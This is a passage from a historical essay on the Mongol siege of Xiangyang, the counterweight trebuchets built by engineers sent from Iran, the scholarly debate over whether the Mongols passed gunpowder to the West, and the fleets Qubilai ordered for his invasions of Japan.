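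Xiangyang had already withstood a northern army, the Jin, which besieged it from late 1206 to early 1207. Avery (2009), in *A Record of the Defense of Xiangyang’s City Wall, 1206-1207*, translates the diary of Zhao Wannian, a junior Song officer who lived through the siege. The Jin had the same kind of engineers that the Mongols later recruited in northern China, so bringing more of them to Xiangyang did not guarantee success.

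At first the Mongols could not stop the Song from sending food and soldiers to Song strongholds by water. Xue Talahai had commanded a navy for the Mongols in the war against the Jin, but they evidently had nothing that could challenge the Song fleet. According to May, that changed when Liu Zheng, a Song general who had defected, advised them to develop a river navy.

Liu Zheng (1211–1275) came from Jin territory and joined the Song as the Jin collapsed. He became one of the best Song commanders in Sichuan, but his pride made enemies of several senior generals. When Möngke's army attacked Sichuan, Liu struggled to hold the city of Luzhou, and after the Mongols withdrew, his superiors gave his service a low grade. He swore at them, they summoned him to headquarters, and he concluded that they meant to harm him. Finding nobody who would hear his complaint, he surrendered Luzhou and its district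 to Qubilai, who gave him a command over Chinese troops. This account comes from the Chinese Text Project's online database, which takes it from Chinese Wikipedia, so the details of the quarrel may be unreliable. According to the same entry, Liu built warships and trained crews for the Mongols in 1270.

Aju, a Mongol general and a grandson of Sübe'etei, commanded the fleet. At first his men attacked Song ships from earthworks they had built along the Han, and added the ships they captured to his fleet. Eventually the fleet was strong enough to fight the Song navy directly. It also moved troops up and down the river, often in boats with paddle wheels.

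Further away, Sayyid Ajall, a Muslim official whom Qubilai had put in charge of operations in Sichuan, took part in what Encyclopaedia Iranica calls a crucial land and river battle in support of the siege.

The cities still held out. A floating bridge between them blocked the river and let each city send troops to help the other. As long as it stood, the Mongols could not effectively attack one city at a time.

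### The request to Iran

In 1271, nearly three years into the siege, a Uyghur general named Alihaiya urged Qubilai to send for western engineers who could build machines that threw stones of 150 lb (68 kg). He promised that Xiangyang would soon fall with their help. Qubilai asked his nephew Abagha for engineers, and Abagha sent Ala al-Din and his pupil Isma'il.

The two men travelled by the imperial post with their families, which suggests that nobody expected them to go home. Paul Pelliot's *Notes on Marco Polo* collects the Chinese references to Abagha, including the *Yuan shi*'s account of this journey. Qubilai gave the engineers military rank and an official residence in the capital, where they built a large trebuchet in front of the Five Gates to show what it could do. They then went south to the siege.

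They reached the camp late in 1272. One earlier scholar dated the first use of their engines to November, but Pelliot thinks that is too early and prefers the very end of the year or the beginning of 1273. That winter Aju's ships broke the floating bridge, and soon afterwards the Mongols took Fancheng by assault. Xiangyang surrendered some weeks later, in March 1273.

### Who built the engines

A Chinese, a Persian and a Venetian account all credit foreigners from the west with the trebuchets, but they name different people. Rashid al-Din, a minister of the Ilkhans, wrote the Persian account in the early fourteenth century as part of his history of the Mongols.

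| Account | Engineers | Place of origin | Detail about the engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese histories | Ala al-Din and his pupil Isma'il | "Mu-fa-li" and "Hsü-lieh" | stones of 125 Chinese pounds (about 75 kg) |
| Rashid al-Din | Talib and his sons Abu Bakr, Ibrahim and Muhammad | Baalbek or Damascus | seven large engines |
| Marco Polo | Niccolò, Maffeo and Marco Polo | Venice | stones of 300 lb (136 kg) or more |

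The Chinese and Persian accounts agree more than they seem to, because Talib was probably another name for Isma'il. The *Yuan shi* gives Isma'il two sons called Abu Bakr and Ibrahim, and Talib's sons have the same names in Rashid al-Din's account. Two historians writing in different languages at opposite ends of Asia are unlikely to have invented the same pair of sons.

Scholars have made different guesses about where the two men came from. *Sino-Western Contacts* (1966) says both came from Baghdad. Encyclopaedia Iranica calls them Persians and suggests Shiraz for Isma'il. Pelliot rejects Shiraz and reads "Hsü-lieh" as Aleppo, which fits Rashid al-Din's uncertain memory of a man from Syria. Pelliot also takes "Mu-fa-li" to be Mayyafariqin, a town in what is now south-eastern Turkey with a reputation for good trebuchet makers.

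If this is right, both men came from the region that Hülegü invaded in 1259–1260. The Mamluks had held Aleppo since then, so Isma'il may well have entered Mongol service during that invasion. Qubilai borrowed him from relatives who had probably acquired him in another war, rather than acquiring him from the people he was fighting in China.

The sources are less clear about what was new in the machines. Rashid al-Din wrote that China had previously had no large trebuchet of a certain kind, but the word for that kind is garbled in the manuscripts. Pelliot considers "Frankish" a probable correction. Mamluk writers used that term for the Ilkhanate's engines at al-Bira in 1275. Pelliot warns that the name does not mean the machines came from Italy.

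Yule concluded that the improvement from the west was the counterweight, because old Chinese drawings of stone-throwers show six or seven designs, all with men pulling ropes.

This is hard to reconcile with Smith's view that the Mongols had found counterweight machines in northern China by the 1230s. If they had, Alihaiya should not have needed engineers from Iran. Perhaps the northern machines were smaller, or Hülegü had taken most of the people who could build them. Yule's explanation is simpler, and the Mongols had probably already used counterweight engines successfully at Baghdad in 1258.

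In Marco Polo's version, the army had been camped outside Xiangyang for three years when he, his father and his uncle offered to make the city surrender quickly. Each siege engine shot one stone, which crashed through the buildings. The people thought it was sorcery and surrendered.

The dates rule this out. Yule calculated that the Polos could not have reached Qubilai's court before the end of 1274, about a year and a half after the surrender. Polo also claims the city held out for three years after the rest of southern China had submitted, but it fell before the main invasion began.

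Defenders of the story have tried to repair it. Two versions of the text leave Marco out, but that does not solve the problem, because his father and uncle made the journey with him. Guillaume Pauthier, another editor, suggested that the two older men gave their advice on an earlier visit, when Qubilai was first considering the siege. But then they could not have rescued an army that had already been waiting for three years. Yule, who was reluctant to believe that Polo had no basis for the story, noticed that the Persian historian Wassaf also seems to put the siege at the end of the conquest. The wrong date may therefore have come from a story already in circulation, and Polo may have added only his family.

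*Sino-Western Contacts* treats the engineers' Muslim names as enough to disprove the claim. The dates are stronger evidence, because Europeans at court could in principle have worked with Muslim engineers, but not before they arrived.

### What a falling weight adds

A simplified calculation shows why Alihaiya wanted such machines. It compares two trebuchets that each throw a 90 kg stone. One is powered by a 10-tonne counterweight falling 3 metres, and the other by 100 men who each pull over a distance of 1.5 metres with a force of 300 newtons, enough to hold up about 30 kg. The calculation assumes that half the energy reaches the stone, which leaves at 45 degrees and meets no air resistance.

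| Step | Counterweight | 100 men on ropes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy put in | 10,000 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 3 m = 294,000 joules | 100 × 300 N × 1.5 m = 45,000 joules |
| Energy in the stone (half) | 147,000 joules | 22,500 joules |
| Speed of the stone, √(2 × energy ÷ mass) | 57 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Range, speed² ÷ 9.8 | about 330 m | about 50 m |

Matching the falling weight would take about 650 men on the ropes. The counterweight trebuchet's longer range also made its crew safer, since at 330 metres they were well beyond the effective range of large crossbows. Pullers working 50 metres from the wall would have been easy targets for the archers on it.

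Most of the counterweight trebuchet's advantage comes from letting its crew store energy slowly with a windlass, whereas men on ropes have to deliver all their energy in a single pull. Ten men working at a steady 100 watts each would need about five minutes to raise the weight, ignoring friction. The time needed to raise the weight is also why the machine shot so slowly.

A ten-tonne counterweight is plausible. *The Book of Ser Marco Polo* quotes a medieval artist who described a counterweight chest full of earth, 8 feet wide, 12 feet deep and two "great toises" long (a toise was about 2 metres). Such a chest would have weighed several times more than ten tonnes.

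The assumption that half the energy reaches the stone is less certain. The small rebuilt traction machines come close to that figure if each person pulled as hard as in this example. But the reported range of the largest Chinese traction machines implies only about 20%. At that efficiency, the hundred men would throw a 90 kg stone 20 metres.

The counterweight trebuchet's efficiency depended on its builder. If all the energy of the falling weight reached the stone, the range would be about 670 metres. By Saimre's figures, a badly tuned machine would reach only 67 metres and the best modern ones 470. So a poor copy with a 10-tonne weight might hardly outshoot a trebuchet pulled by a hundred men. This is probably the best reason for bringing Ala al-Din and Isma'il to China in person, since a drawing would not have shown anyone how to tune the machine.

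The counterweight trebuchet's greater power did not necessarily bring down walls. According to the Chinese histories, the stones broke through everything they hit and sank 7 or 8 feet into the ground, and the noise alarmed the garrison. Polo also describes wrecked buildings and terrified people, but neither account mentions a breach in the city wall.

### Ending the siege or shortening it

The main evidence that the trebuchets decided the siege is timing. The two cities had resisted for four years, and both fell within about three months of the engineers' arrival. Alihaiya had predicted this result before anyone built a machine. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes the two engineers as central to the siege's success, and the *Yuan shi* gave each of them a biography, an unusual honour for engineers.

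The bombardment could also have persuaded the defenders to surrender even if it did not breach the walls. They had watched Mongol attacks fail for years and had some reason to think they could keep holding out. Stones smashing houses well inside the walls, thrown by engines they could not easily reach, would have made holding out much less attractive.

But the engines arrived just as the blockade was succeeding. Aju's fleet gained control of more and more of the river and then destroyed the bridge. May connects the fall of Fancheng with the loss of the bridge, without mentioning the new trebuchets. Xiangyang then had no twin city, no river crossing and little prospect of relief. A commander in that position might have surrendered in the spring of 1273 even without facing a counterweight trebuchet. May describes the blockade but no famine, so it is uncertain how hungry the city was by then.

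Yule recounts from Chinese histories that Sübe'etei's engines at Kaifeng threw quarters of millstones that smashed battlements and watchtowers, yet the city held out until the next year. Heavy stones evidently did not force a large garrison to surrender while it still hoped for help.

The written sources cannot settle how far the trebuchet decided the siege, because each tends to credit its own hero. May's account of the fleet and the bridge comes from the *Yuan shi*'s biography of Aju, and the story of the journey from Iran comes from its biographies of the two engineers. According to Pelliot, the compilers took many of these biographies from funerary inscriptions and private notices, which makes them generally less reliable than the history's main annals. Rashid al-Din served the court that had sent the engineers, and Polo credited his own family.

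The engines seem more likely to have shortened the siege than to have decided it. Without them, the Mongols would still have controlled the river and the forts along it, with an army that had already stayed for four years. They would probably have taken Fancheng with heavier losses, or starved both cities out. This might have taken anywhere from a few more months to a couple of years, and there is no good way to narrow the range.

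The fleet seems to have contributed more than the trebuchets. If the Song had kept the river open, they could have replaced food and men as fast as the bombardment wore them down, and the city could have held out against seven slow engines, much as Kaifeng did at first. But each contribution depended on the other. The trebuchets did more damage to morale because no help was coming, and the bombardment made the isolation harder to bear. Assigning each a fixed share of the victory is therefore somewhat artificial.

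The Song were a river power, and the Mongols had Chinese officers other than Liu Zheng who could have suggested building a fleet. Liu gave early advice based on his knowledge of how the Song defended their rivers, and perhaps got the ships started sooner. Ala al-Din and Isma'il were also replaceable for Abagha, since the Ilkhanate had other engineers, but the nearest substitute was thousands of kilometres from the army at Xiangyang.

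Saving even a few months could have been valuable. Qubilai apparently undertook no other operations against the Song during the siege, so a delay at Xiangyang could hold up the whole conquest, though it is less certain by how much. E. H. Parker, in a note added to *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*, writes that Qubilai decided on the full invasion only in 1273 and that his general Bayan did not set out until 1274. Bayan might therefore have left on the same date even if Xiangyang had surrendered in the autumn of 1273 instead of March. But if the city had held out until 1275, he would have had to wait or leave a hostile fortress behind him.

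### The Song copy

According to a passage from the official history of the Song, which Yule prints in translation, Song engineers copied the Muslims' engines in 1273, after the frontier cities had fallen. They supposedly made ingenious improvements that produced a far better machine.

The claim to have copied the counterweight trebuchet is believable, because Chinese carpenters had built frames, beams and slings for centuries and mainly had to replace the rope crew with a weight. But the claim to have surpassed the original so quickly sounds like pride. Without someone like Isma'il to tune them, the first copies may well have shot badly, and the history mentions no battle in which they made a difference.

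The same passage describes a defence against the new engines. Workers made ropes of rice straw, 4 inches thick and 34 feet long, joined them in groups of twenty, laid them over the tops of buildings and covered them with clay. The straw would have cushioned the blow, and the clay kept it from catching fire. Towers and houses covered this way reportedly took no damage from fire arrows or 100 lb stones. If these are Chinese pounds, the stones were about a fifth lighter than those used at Xiangyang, which the covering might not have stopped.

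This defence also suggests that the Song took the engines seriously, whatever had made Xiangyang surrender. They were protecting roofs and towers, the same targets that the Chinese histories and Polo describe in that siege.

The copies and the straw did not save the Song dynasty. Bayan's army appeared before Hankou, where the Han meets the Yangtze, in January 1275, and the Song emperor accepted Qubilai as his overlord in March 1276. But the Mongols' other enemies soon had the new weapon too. In 1282 the Chams, in what is now southern Vietnam, used "Muslim" engines against Qubilai's troops, and Pelliot thinks the Burmese probably did the same in 1300.

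## Whether the Mongols passed gunpowder on to the West

Two engineers, whose names and journey we know, brought the counterweight trebuchet to northern China in the thirteenth century. Gunpowder spread from China to the Islamic world and Europe in the same century, but no source names anyone who carried it. The Mongols are the obvious candidates because they ruled most of the land in between and had moved Chinese siege crews to Iran in the 1250s.

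Historians who credit the Mongols with passing on gunpowder may mean that Mongol armies used it in China, that they also used it in western Asia, or that other peoples learned from them how to make it. Evidence for one of these claims does not prove the next, because an army can leave a weapon behind when it campaigns elsewhere, or use it for years against enemies who never learn what is in it.

### Bombs and fire-lances in China

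Kaifeng's defenders had gunpowder a century before the Mongols arrived. *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu* (Needham, 1979) quotes Li Gang, a Song commander who ordered his men to use "thunder bombs" against the Jin in 1126. These early bombs contained little saltpetre and probably burned violently instead of exploding. Descriptions of highly destructive explosions begin around 1230.

The official history of the Jin describes another weapon, the fire-lance. Its makers rolled sixteen layers of thick yellow paper into a tube about two feet long, filled it with charcoal, sulphur, saltpetre, powdered iron and arsenic, and tied it to the end of a lance. When a soldier lit it, flames shot out more than ten feet. According to the history, soldiers used many of these when Kaifeng was under siege. This was probably the Mongol siege of 1232, when the Jin were defending the city. Needham dates it to 1126, but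 the Jin were the attackers then.

The fire-lances of 1232 were used against the Mongols, so they are only indirect evidence of what the Mongols themselves had. The best evidence that the Mongols used gunpowder weapons is later. Divers have found ceramic bombs off Japan, where Qubilai sent fleets in 1274 and 1281. In 1280, when the Yuan ruled all of China, a spark set off some fire-lances in a city arsenal and the fire spread to the bombs. *A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China* reports that the explosion left a crater ten feet deep and killed about a hundred people.

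Nobody in this debate denies that the Mongols used gunpowder in East Asia. But Hülegü left Mongolia in 1253, two decades before the first Mongol fleet sailed for Japan. *An Enquiry into Gunpowder Weapons Used by Hülegü in the Middle East* (Oğuz 2023) dates the Mongols' first use of gunpowder to the 1230s. This is likely, given how many Jin artillerymen they had recruited by then, but the evidence is thinner than for later use.

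The Mongols may have encountered guns in their first wars. Haw (2013), in *The Mongol Empire*, argues from Chinese sources that true guns had quite probably appeared by 1200. The magazine *Archaeology* reports two metal cannons from what had been Western Xia, one with an iron ball and some powder still in the barrel. They may date from the early thirteenth century, but neither has an inscription. Needham puts the first true guns at about 1290. Whichever date is right, it is weak evidence about Hülegü's campaign, because no reliable source mentions a gun in the Middle East for another hundred years.

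### Naft, fire and meteors

Haw, Allsen and the historians Iqtidar Alam Khan and Peter Jackson think the Mongols took gunpowder to western Asia. Raphael, in a 2009 article on the sieges along the Euphrates, and May, in his earlier work, found no good evidence that they did. Haw's bibliography lists neither Raphael nor May. Oğuz answers Raphael and May, mostly by rereading Persian writers alongside the *Wujing Zongyao*, a Song military manual of 1044.

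No known text plainly describes a Mongol explosive going off in Iran or Iraq, so the argument is about what a few words meant.

Juvaini's list of Hülegü's Chinese crews includes naft throwers. Taken literally, the term means men who threw burning petroleum, and May holds that nothing in the text requires a different reading. Oğuz replies that gunpowder had long been the main incendiary in China, and that Persian writers who had no name for it used the nearest word they knew. Fetching petroleum throwers from China would also have been odd, since armies in the Middle East had used petroleum for centuries.

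However, the Chinese also used petroleum. Needham describes a Chinese pump that shot burning naphtha, and notes that tenth-century Chinese rulers gave each other so much naphtha that they must have been distilling it themselves. The naft throwers of 1253 could have used naphtha, gunpowder or both. Oğuz dates the use of naft to mean gunpowder to the second half of the thirteenth century, and Juvaini was writing at the start of that period.

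The evidence about craftsmen whom the Mongols conscripted in northern China has a similar problem. The *Yuan shi* mentions workers in "fire" alongside those in iron and wood. These could be gunpowder makers, as some historians translate the term, since the Chinese for gunpowder means "fire drug", or they could be men who tended furnaces. Raphael finds only carpenters and blacksmiths among the specialists recruited for the western campaigns. Even if the "fire" workers did make gunpowder, the passage describes their conscription in China and does not show that any of them went to Iran.

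Raphael and Oğuz also disagree about the *charkh* throwers whom Rashid al-Din lists among Hülegü's Chinese crews. Raphael takes *charkh* to mean a round object, which would make the throwers trebuchet crews. Oğuz says it was a crossbow with a winding mechanism, and Rashid al-Din's translators support this. Oğuz is probably right, but a crossbow can shoot plain bolts, so this reading is only weak evidence for gunpowder.

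The most important passage is Juvaini's account of the siege of Maymun-Diz in 1256, which says that the great Chinese crossbow, the "ox's bow", burned many of the castle's soldiers with its "meteoric shafts". May considers this a literary flourish, and adds that if the shafts did burn people, they could have carried petroleum. The image would have come easily to a Muslim writer describing an attack on heretics, because in the Qur'an shooting stars are missiles thrown at devils.

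Oğuz has two good replies. Qutb al-Din Shirazi, who described the same kind of crossbow, wrote that its makers wrapped the arrow shafts in horse or ox hide, perhaps to protect them from fire. Hamdallah Mustawfi, a Persian historian who died in the 1340s, wrote that the Mongols shot "fire arrowheads" at the castle. Oğuz treats the hide as definite proof of fire arrows, but hide can also strengthen a shaft. Still, the hide and Mustawfi's account together make real fire at least as likely as a figure of speech.

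It is harder to show that the fire came from gunpowder. The *Wujing Zongyao*, a Chinese manual, describes a crossbow with three bows, also called the "eight-ox crossbow", and says its arrows could carry gunpowder. This is close to Juvaini's name for the weapon and Shirazi's description of it, so the Mongols apparently had this Chinese machine and Chinese crews to operate it. This is the strongest argument for Oğuz's view, but it shows only that the crews could have used gunpowder.

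### Rockets and blue poison

Haw and Oğuz go further and argue that the arrows were rockets. Haw points out that *liuxing*, "meteor", was a Chinese term for rocket-assisted arrows, and suggests that Juvaini was translating it. In Haw's reconstruction, the crew lit a fuse and shot the arrow from the crossbow. The fuse lit a tube of powder in mid-air, and the burning powder pushed the arrow farther. The delay would have kept the flames away from the crew.

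The main reason for supposing this is the very long range Juvaini gives for the crossbow. Smith considered a rocket as one explanation. He added 400 to 500 metres of rocket flight to a crossbow shot of 420 metres, for a total of 800 to 900 metres. This is enough if Juvaini was counting in feet, but less than half the distance if he meant paces. Mustawfi gives an even longer range of half a parasang, which Oğuz estimates at two to three kilometres. Oğuz writes that only a rocket could reach the recorded ranges, but by Smith's arithmetic a rocket could not reach most of them either. Mustawfi's figure is probably an exaggeration too.

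Rockets at Maymun-Diz are possible by Needham's chronology, but they would also be early. Needham thinks that someone first tied a fire-lance backwards to an arrow early in the thirteenth century, and that rockets were well established as weapons only in the fourteenth. He once dated them to about 1000, because the *Wujing Zongyao* has drawings of "fire arrows" that look like later rockets. He changed his mind because the Chinese used the same name for ordinary incendiary arrows and for rockets.

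Oğuz's most original argument is that the "blue poison" which, according to Mustawfi, the arrowheads carried was gunpowder. It reportedly weighed more than 600 dirams, or about 1.2 kg, which Oğuz compares with the 1.5 to 2 kg of powder in a Song bamboo bomb. It would be strange to use so much poison, but gunpowder is not blue, and Mustawfi was writing some three generations after the siege. Oğuz also argues that the poison must have consisted of solid particles, because the diram was based on the weight of barley grains. That does not follow, since a unit based on grain can also be used to weigh liquids.

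Scholars who believe the Mongols used gunpowder disagree about what the weapon was. Khan identified the "ox's bow" as a trebuchet for throwing bombs, but Shirazi's description rules this out. Haw thinks the arrows carried explosive charges, partly because Juvaini says they burned many people while the defenders' stones killed only one. However, Juvaini served the besiegers and had a strong motive to write that.

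If the Mongols had bombs in the west, their later wars with the Mamluks should show some sign of them. The Mamluk accounts of the sieges of al-Bira describe stones, ropes and a moat full of wood, but apparently no explosions. After the battle of Homs in 1281, the Mamluk sultan Qalawun took captured Mongol crossbows back to Damascus. As Oğuz reports it, the description of these crossbows mentions three bows and the rollers for winding the ropes, but no powder. These omissions count against regular use of explosives, but less against an occasional fire arrow, which writers might not have thought worth describing.

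It seems somewhat more likely than not that Hülegü's crews used some gunpowder at Maymun-Diz, probably to make arrows burn. The evidence for rockets and explosive bombs is much weaker.

### The first recipes and guns outside China

Most of the earlier dates in this table are Needham's.

| Date | Evidence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| about 1240 | Ibn al-Baytar's book of medicines mentions saltpetre | Islamic world |
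| 1267 | Roger Bacon describes gunpowder | Europe |
| 1280 or later | Hasan al-Rammah gives recipes and describes rockets | Islamic world |
| about 1280 | the *Liber Ignium*, a Latin book of fire recipes | Europe |
| about 1290 | first true metal guns (Haw: by 1200) | China |
| 1326–1327 | first known picture of a cannon | Europe |
| 1360s | first reliable mentions of cannon | Middle East |
| 1382 | first reliable mention of firearms | Russia |

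Knowledge of gunpowder very probably came to the West from China. Arabic writers called saltpetre "Chinese snow", and al-Rammah, who died in 1295, called his rockets "Chinese arrows". The historian Tonio Andrade points out that Chinese recipes vary widely, as one would expect from centuries of experiment, while European ones start out close to the best proportions for an explosive. Some early European recipes also contain arsenic, which Chinese makers used even though it does nothing to improve the powder. Europeans are less likely to have arrived at a useless ingredient independently than at a good recipe.

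The dates do not fit a simple account in which Hülegü's men taught their neighbours. Arabic texts mention saltpetre more than a decade before Hülegü set out. Bacon's description is older than any surviving Arabic recipe, and guns appear in Europe decades before they appear in the Middle East, as Allsen noted with some surprise. Russia, under Mongol rule since about 1240, comes last. This order may partly reflect which books happened to survive. But if Mongol armies had been the main teachers, Iran and Russia should have been among the first to learn.

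Al-Rammah is the best candidate for someone who learned from the Mongols' crews. He wrote in Mamluk territory in the 1280s, around the time Qalawun brought home the captured crossbows. He and Mustawfi both used the phrase "Chinese arrows", which Mustawfi applied to what the Mongols shot at Maymun-Diz. Prisoners or deserters could have explained how to make the powder. But no source connects him with any such person, and "Chinese arrow" could simply mean an arrow from China.

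Needham doubted that the Mongols passed gunpowder on to the West. He argued that when they defeated a European army at Liegnitz in Poland in 1241, there were no firearms that a mounted archer could have used. The Polish chronicler Jan Długosz describes the Mongols using poisonous smoke there, but he wrote two centuries later, and the Chinese had made toxic smoke long before they had gunpowder. Needham's argument is sound for horsemen in open battle but does not apply to Hülegü's siege crews, who worked on foot and did not need weapons that could be used on horseback.

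Needham preferred to look at individual travellers:

- Franciscan friars went to the Mongol court as envoys around 1253. One of them, William of Rubruck, later met Bacon, who was also a Franciscan. This would fit Bacon's date, but nobody knows what the friars saw of gunpowder.
- Rabban Bar Sauma, a Christian priest from Beijing, reached Rome in 1287 and went on to Bordeaux. He came too late to have told Bacon anything, though not too late for the first European guns.
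- Italian merchants lived in China in the thirteenth century, and any of them could have brought home a recipe. Marco Polo left too late to have brought the first one.

Needham imagined a Chinese gunner travelling west with one of these parties between 1260 and 1300, but admitted that "history has not heard of him". Passing on the recipe for gunpowder may not have required a gunner. Bacon described a toy the size of a thumb that made a terrifying bang. It seems to have been a firecracker, and a merchant could have carried one in his luggage. But a craftsman would have been much more useful for making a gun that did not burst. Needham thought Europeans had copied the vase shape of their first guns from Chinese ones.

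All these people travelled through Mongol lands, so gunpowder could have spread because of the empire without any help from its armies. May, in *An Earth-shattering kaboom!*, accepts that gunpowder reached Europe, South Asia and the Middle East during the Mongol period, but leaves open how Bacon got his recipes. Both sides can accept that Mongol rule helped gunpowder to spread and still disagree about whether Hülegü's crews carried it.

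### Evidence that could settle it

Oğuz's article, the main recent contribution, reinterprets old texts but reports no new find. For Hülegü's campaign, the best evidence would be a bomb casing like the ones from Japan, with traces of saltpetre and sulphur inside, found in a layer firmly dated to the 1250s. Maymun-Diz would be the natural place to look, but scholars still dispute exactly where the castle stood. Saltpetre dissolves in water, so a pot without residue would prove little. A supply list that included saltpetre, or a letter from someone who heard an explosion at Baghdad, would be almost as good as a casing.

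Even finding a bomb at Maymun-Diz would not show that anyone in the region learned to make them. Showing that would require a text that identifies who passed on the knowledge, such as a note by al-Rammah saying he got a recipe from a Chinese prisoner, or a friar's account of buying a recipe.

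## Ordering ships from conquered shipyards to invade Japan

The ceramic bombs that divers found off Japan probably went down with the fleet Qubilai sent there in 1281. Twenty years earlier the Mongols had hardly any warships. They built up their navy by capturing ships, recruiting sailors and ordering new vessels from shipyards in the countries they had conquered. This worked very well on the rivers of China, but both invasions of Japan failed, and historians disagree about how much the ships contributed to the failures.

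### The fleet that defeated the Song

The fleet that had closed the river at Xiangyang kept growing after the city fell. According to Miller's *Fir and Empire*, a history of Chinese forestry, the Yuan built another 2,000 warships in 1273, half at Xiangyang and half at Kaifeng. Kaifeng built 800 more the next year, bringing the total to perhaps 6,000. *The Origins of the Lost Fleet of the Mongol Empire* (Sasaki, 2015) points out that Chinese histories rarely specify which types of ship they count, so such totals may include every small boat.

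Over the winter of 1274–75 the fleet came down the Han into the Yangtze. At Yangluo, a Song fort where the two rivers meet, Aju used half his ships to hold off the Song navy and the rest to land infantry and then cavalry. In March 1275, further downstream, the Yuan navy beat a Song force of reportedly 5,000 vessels and captured 2,000 of them.

Near Jiao Mountain the Song chained their ships together in groups of ten to leave Aju no room to manoeuvre between them. Aju placed archers in well-protected ships on both wings, and they set the chained ships on fire while his centre advanced. May regards this as steppe warfare on water. He dates the battle to 1274, but the fleet was still on its way down the Han that winter. July 1275, when the Yuan defeated the Song's coastal fleet, seems more likely.

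The Yuan then needed ships for the open sea. They took over nearly 800 from the Song coastal fleet and used one undamaged warship as the model for a hundred more. Two pirate chiefs, Zhu Qing and Zhang Xuan, brought 500 large ships and thousands of experienced sailors. After the Song emperor surrendered in 1276, this fleet chased the rest of the court down the coast and destroyed its last ships at Yamen in Guangdong in 1279.

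The navy clearly counts as an acquired capability, since the Mongols could hardly have conquered the Song without it. Only some of its ships were built to order, and many of the others came with crews who already knew how to sail them.

### Nine hundred ships from Korea

Korea had a strong shipbuilding tradition, and from 1259 its king was a man Qubilai had put on the throne. In 1266 Qubilai told him to build 1,000 ships, but Korean rebels held out until 1273 and delayed the work. In January 1274 the Mongols ordered 900 ships for an invasion of Japan, to be ready by the start of summer. Loggers cleared hills in south-west Korea to supply more than 30,000 shipwrights under a Korean general, Kim Panggyong. Qubilai's chief shipwright, Ji Gongzhi, travelled between the yards in Korea, Shandong and Xiangyang.

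To meet that deadline, the Koreans had to finish about six ships a day for five months, with about 33 workers per ship. They could probably do this only if many of the ships were small and most of the "shipwrights" were sawing and hauling timber. This fits Rossabi's estimate that the fleet had 300 large vessels and 400 to 500 small ones.

The fleet sailed in November 1274 with about 20,000 Mongol and northern Chinese soldiers, 6,000 Korean soldiers and at least 6,700 Korean sailors. Delgado notes in *Khubilai Khan's Lost Fleet* that modern scholars think there were considerably fewer ships and soldiers than the Chinese records list. The army took the islands of Tsushima and Iki, landed on Kyushu, burned the port of Hakata and left within days.

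Miller and May both describe a storm. Sasaki doubts that there was a violent one, and thinks the army had returned to its ships before any storm arrived. A Japanese text mentions a priest looking for a cloth to keep the rain off a statue of the Buddha, which suggests ordinary bad weather. In the *Yuan shi*, the troops retreated because they were disorganised and had shot all their arrows. The attack may also have been a raid to damage the Song's trade with Japan, in which case it largely succeeded. The first invasion is weak evidence of bad shipbuilding, since the ships carried a large army across the strait.

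### Two fleets in 1281

After Yamen, Qubilai could also use the Song shipyards. He ordered 600 ships from the southern port of Quanzhou, from Yangzhou near the mouth of the Yangtze, and from towns further inland. He had the remains of the Song fleet repaired and put former Song officers in charge of building ships on the coast. Korea had to supply another 900 ships and, according to the Asia Business Daily, 10,000 soldiers and 15,000 sailors.

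The usual total for 1281 is 4,400 ships. Kunitake and Voytishek (2025), in *Results of Underwater Excavations at Takashima Island*, divide it as follows.

| | Eastern fleet | Southern fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Sailed from | Korea | mouth of the Yangtze |
| Ships | 900 | 3,500 |
| Men | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Origin of the men | Mongols, northern Chinese, Koreans | mostly former Song subjects |

If the 600 ships were the only new ones in the southern fleet, about five out of six ships in that fleet were older. These would have been former warships, merchant ships and pirate ships, many of which needed refitting. Other ports may also have received orders, so the share of new ships could be higher. Miller also mentions 3,000 more ships from Korean yards, which is hard to reconcile with an eastern fleet of 900.

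Historians also disagree about the total. May qualifies it with "if the sources are to be believed". Conlan (2017), reviewing Sasaki's book, criticises it for treating 4,000 ships first as a possibility and later as a fact, and for ignoring the archaeologist Kenzō Hayashida and others, who think the fleet was a tenth of that size.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Sasaki defends the high figure by arguing that it included boats that larger ships towed or carried on deck. Marco Polo described big Chinese ships that each had two or three large tenders and up to ten small boats. Sasaki suggests that 15 or 20 vessels may have worked together as one unit. At that rate, 4,400 vessels would include only 220 to 290 large ships, even fewer than Hayashida's total. If 140,000 men sailed in 4,400 vessels, each carried only about 32 on average, which also suggests that many of the vessels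 were small.

The two fleets were supposed to meet at Iki in mid-June. The eastern fleet left Korea in May and arrived in time, but Arahan, who commanded the southern fleet, fell ill and Atahai replaced him. The southern fleet left about six weeks after the eastern one. Meanwhile, the eastern fleet attacked Hakata alone and failed. Its commanders complained that their ships were rotting and that their men had nothing to eat.

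The fleets finally met near Hirado, well to the south-west of Iki. Sasaki dates the meeting to late July and Miller to mid-August. The ships moved into Imari Bay, beside the island of Takashima, where a typhoon struck them in August. According to the *Yuan shi*, the senior commanders took the ships that could still sail and abandoned their troops. The Japanese killed most of those left behind but spared the men from the former Song state.

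The reported losses vary. One source estimates that 70,000 of the southern fleet's 100,000 men died, while according to a Korean chronicle, all of them did. Sasaki reports that perhaps 90% of the ships were lost. But Miller writes that the Yuan sent 3,000 storm-damaged ships for repair the next year, which would be impossible if that many had sunk. The 90% may include ships that were damaged and later recovered, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

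### The wrecks at Takashima

Fishermen at Takashima had long brought up Chinese pots from the seabed, and one found a Yuan officer's bronze seal dated 1277 while gathering shellfish. For decades divers recovered only loose timbers, anchors and weapons, because shipworms had eaten any wood that mud did not cover. Archaeologists found the first hull in 2011, a second in 2014 and a third in 2023.

The timbers can show where a ship was built, because Korean and Chinese shipwrights worked differently. Korean shipwrights built flat-bottomed, box-shaped hulls from very thick planks, which they joined with wooden tenons. Chinese shipwrights used iron nails instead and usually divided the hull with bulkheads, or cross-walls. They mostly built flat or rounded bottoms on the Yangtze, for shallow water, and V-shaped ones in Fujian, further south, for the open sea.

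In an earlier thesis, *The origin of the lost fleet of the mongol empire*, Sasaki analysed loose timbers and found that most came from smaller vessels built along the Yangtze. Large V-shaped cargo ships and Korean ships seemed to account for only a small part, though he did not consider the evidence conclusive. Conlan's review describes the lost vessels as a variety of craft, including river barges, made almost entirely of southern Chinese timber.

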